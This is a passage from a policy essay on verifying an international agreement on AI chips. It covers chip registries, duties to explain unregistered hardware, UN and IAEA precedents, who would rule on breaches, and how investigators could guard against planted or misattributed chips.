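Registration shortens the chain most. If the registry is accurate, investigators in the earlier example would need to show only that the chip was genuine and in Z, and the probability that both are true is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%. But any large registry contains clerical errors, so an agreement that treated every discrepancy as a breach would constantly put honest states in violation.

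A better rule would treat one unregistered chip as a reason to ask questions and a large unexplained total as a breach. The limit on unexplained chips should apply to the whole country. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine for a large training run, so a state could stay under a per-site limit and still break the agreement.

The duty to admit inspectors also has a precedent in the 2018 report of the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen. The UAE had seized an explosive boat that the Houthis had used, but the panel saw only images and other people's analysis of it, so it left the boat's origin out of its findings. It found the UAE in non-compliance for not giving unhindered access and not reporting the seizure on time. The panel could make that finding without a serial number or sales record, but it learned nothing about who had supplied the boat.

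A duty to explain unregistered chips would fix the weak step in the Iran finding. If a state has promised to account for such chips by a deadline, its silence is a breach in itself, so nobody has to treat it as proof of something else. The deadline should allow enough time to search company records, perhaps 60 or 90 days. A state's explanation may also prove true. In 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which blamed contaminated second-hand equipment from abroad. Two years later, after testing parts from Pakistan, the agency concluded that its results broadly supported this account for most of the particles.

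### Published proposals and who would judge

Existing proposals combine several of these duties. Belfield's *Secure Chips Agreement* is one of the four institutions proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would begin with unique identifiers and a registry, then add chain-of-custody checks and random audits, and later add security features to the chips. Only states that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency could import the most advanced chips. Suppliers could therefore punish a breach by stopping deliveries, which is practical because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies. The threat is weaker against a state that makes its own accelerators, as China does, or already has enough smuggled ones.

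An agreement made in the next few years would have to rely mainly on labels, registries and visits. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that can measure their own use for regulators would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari also argues for hardware that shows visible traces of tampering, as IAEA seals do, since no hardware can resist every attack by a state. The agreement could then require a state to explain a broken seal, even if nobody could prove who broke it.

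The agreement would also have to settle who decides whether a state is in breach. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, so either could block one condemning it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, which they could do in the agreement. A faster option is a governing board that decides by majority vote, as the IAEA's does. Russia's 2018 veto shows why a separate body would be useful. The veto stopped the Council from endorsing the panel's finding, but Russia could not withdraw the finding itself.

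### Planted and misattributed hardware

An agreement would give a state's rivals a reason to fake evidence against it. Attestation would not expose a planted chip, because a genuine H100 passes the check wherever it is. An intelligence service could easily afford an H100, at about $30,000, and could pay a dealer to say that it came from a particular data centre. A single module bought on the open market should therefore never be enough for a finding against a state.

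Planting a working data centre is far harder. A thousand servers would cost about $300 million, and the forger would have to install them in the accused state, supply ten megawatts of power and create years of invoices and logs. A forger could more plausibly plant a few machines in a real data centre, where the operator's staff might not notice them among thousands of others. Investigators should look for evidence that the forger could not easily have made, such as network logs from before the accusation, electricity bills and the accused state's own purchase records. They could follow the example of the UN staff who used Houthi launch videos to check debris in Saudi hands.

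Honest errors are probably a more common danger than plots. A mistyped serial number, an unrecorded repair or a sale of used equipment could lead investigators to the wrong company or country. The accused state should be able to examine the chip, repeat the attestation with its own equipment and see the sales records, with trade secrets removed. Inspectors could seal the module in front of both sides and send it to a laboratory that both accept.

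These safeguards take time, and a state could use them to delay a finding while it moved the other chips. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the state to leave all the hardware at the site in place, under seals or cameras, until the examination ended. If the state removed the machines, investigators could establish that breach from the broken seals alone, even if they never learned who bought the first chip.
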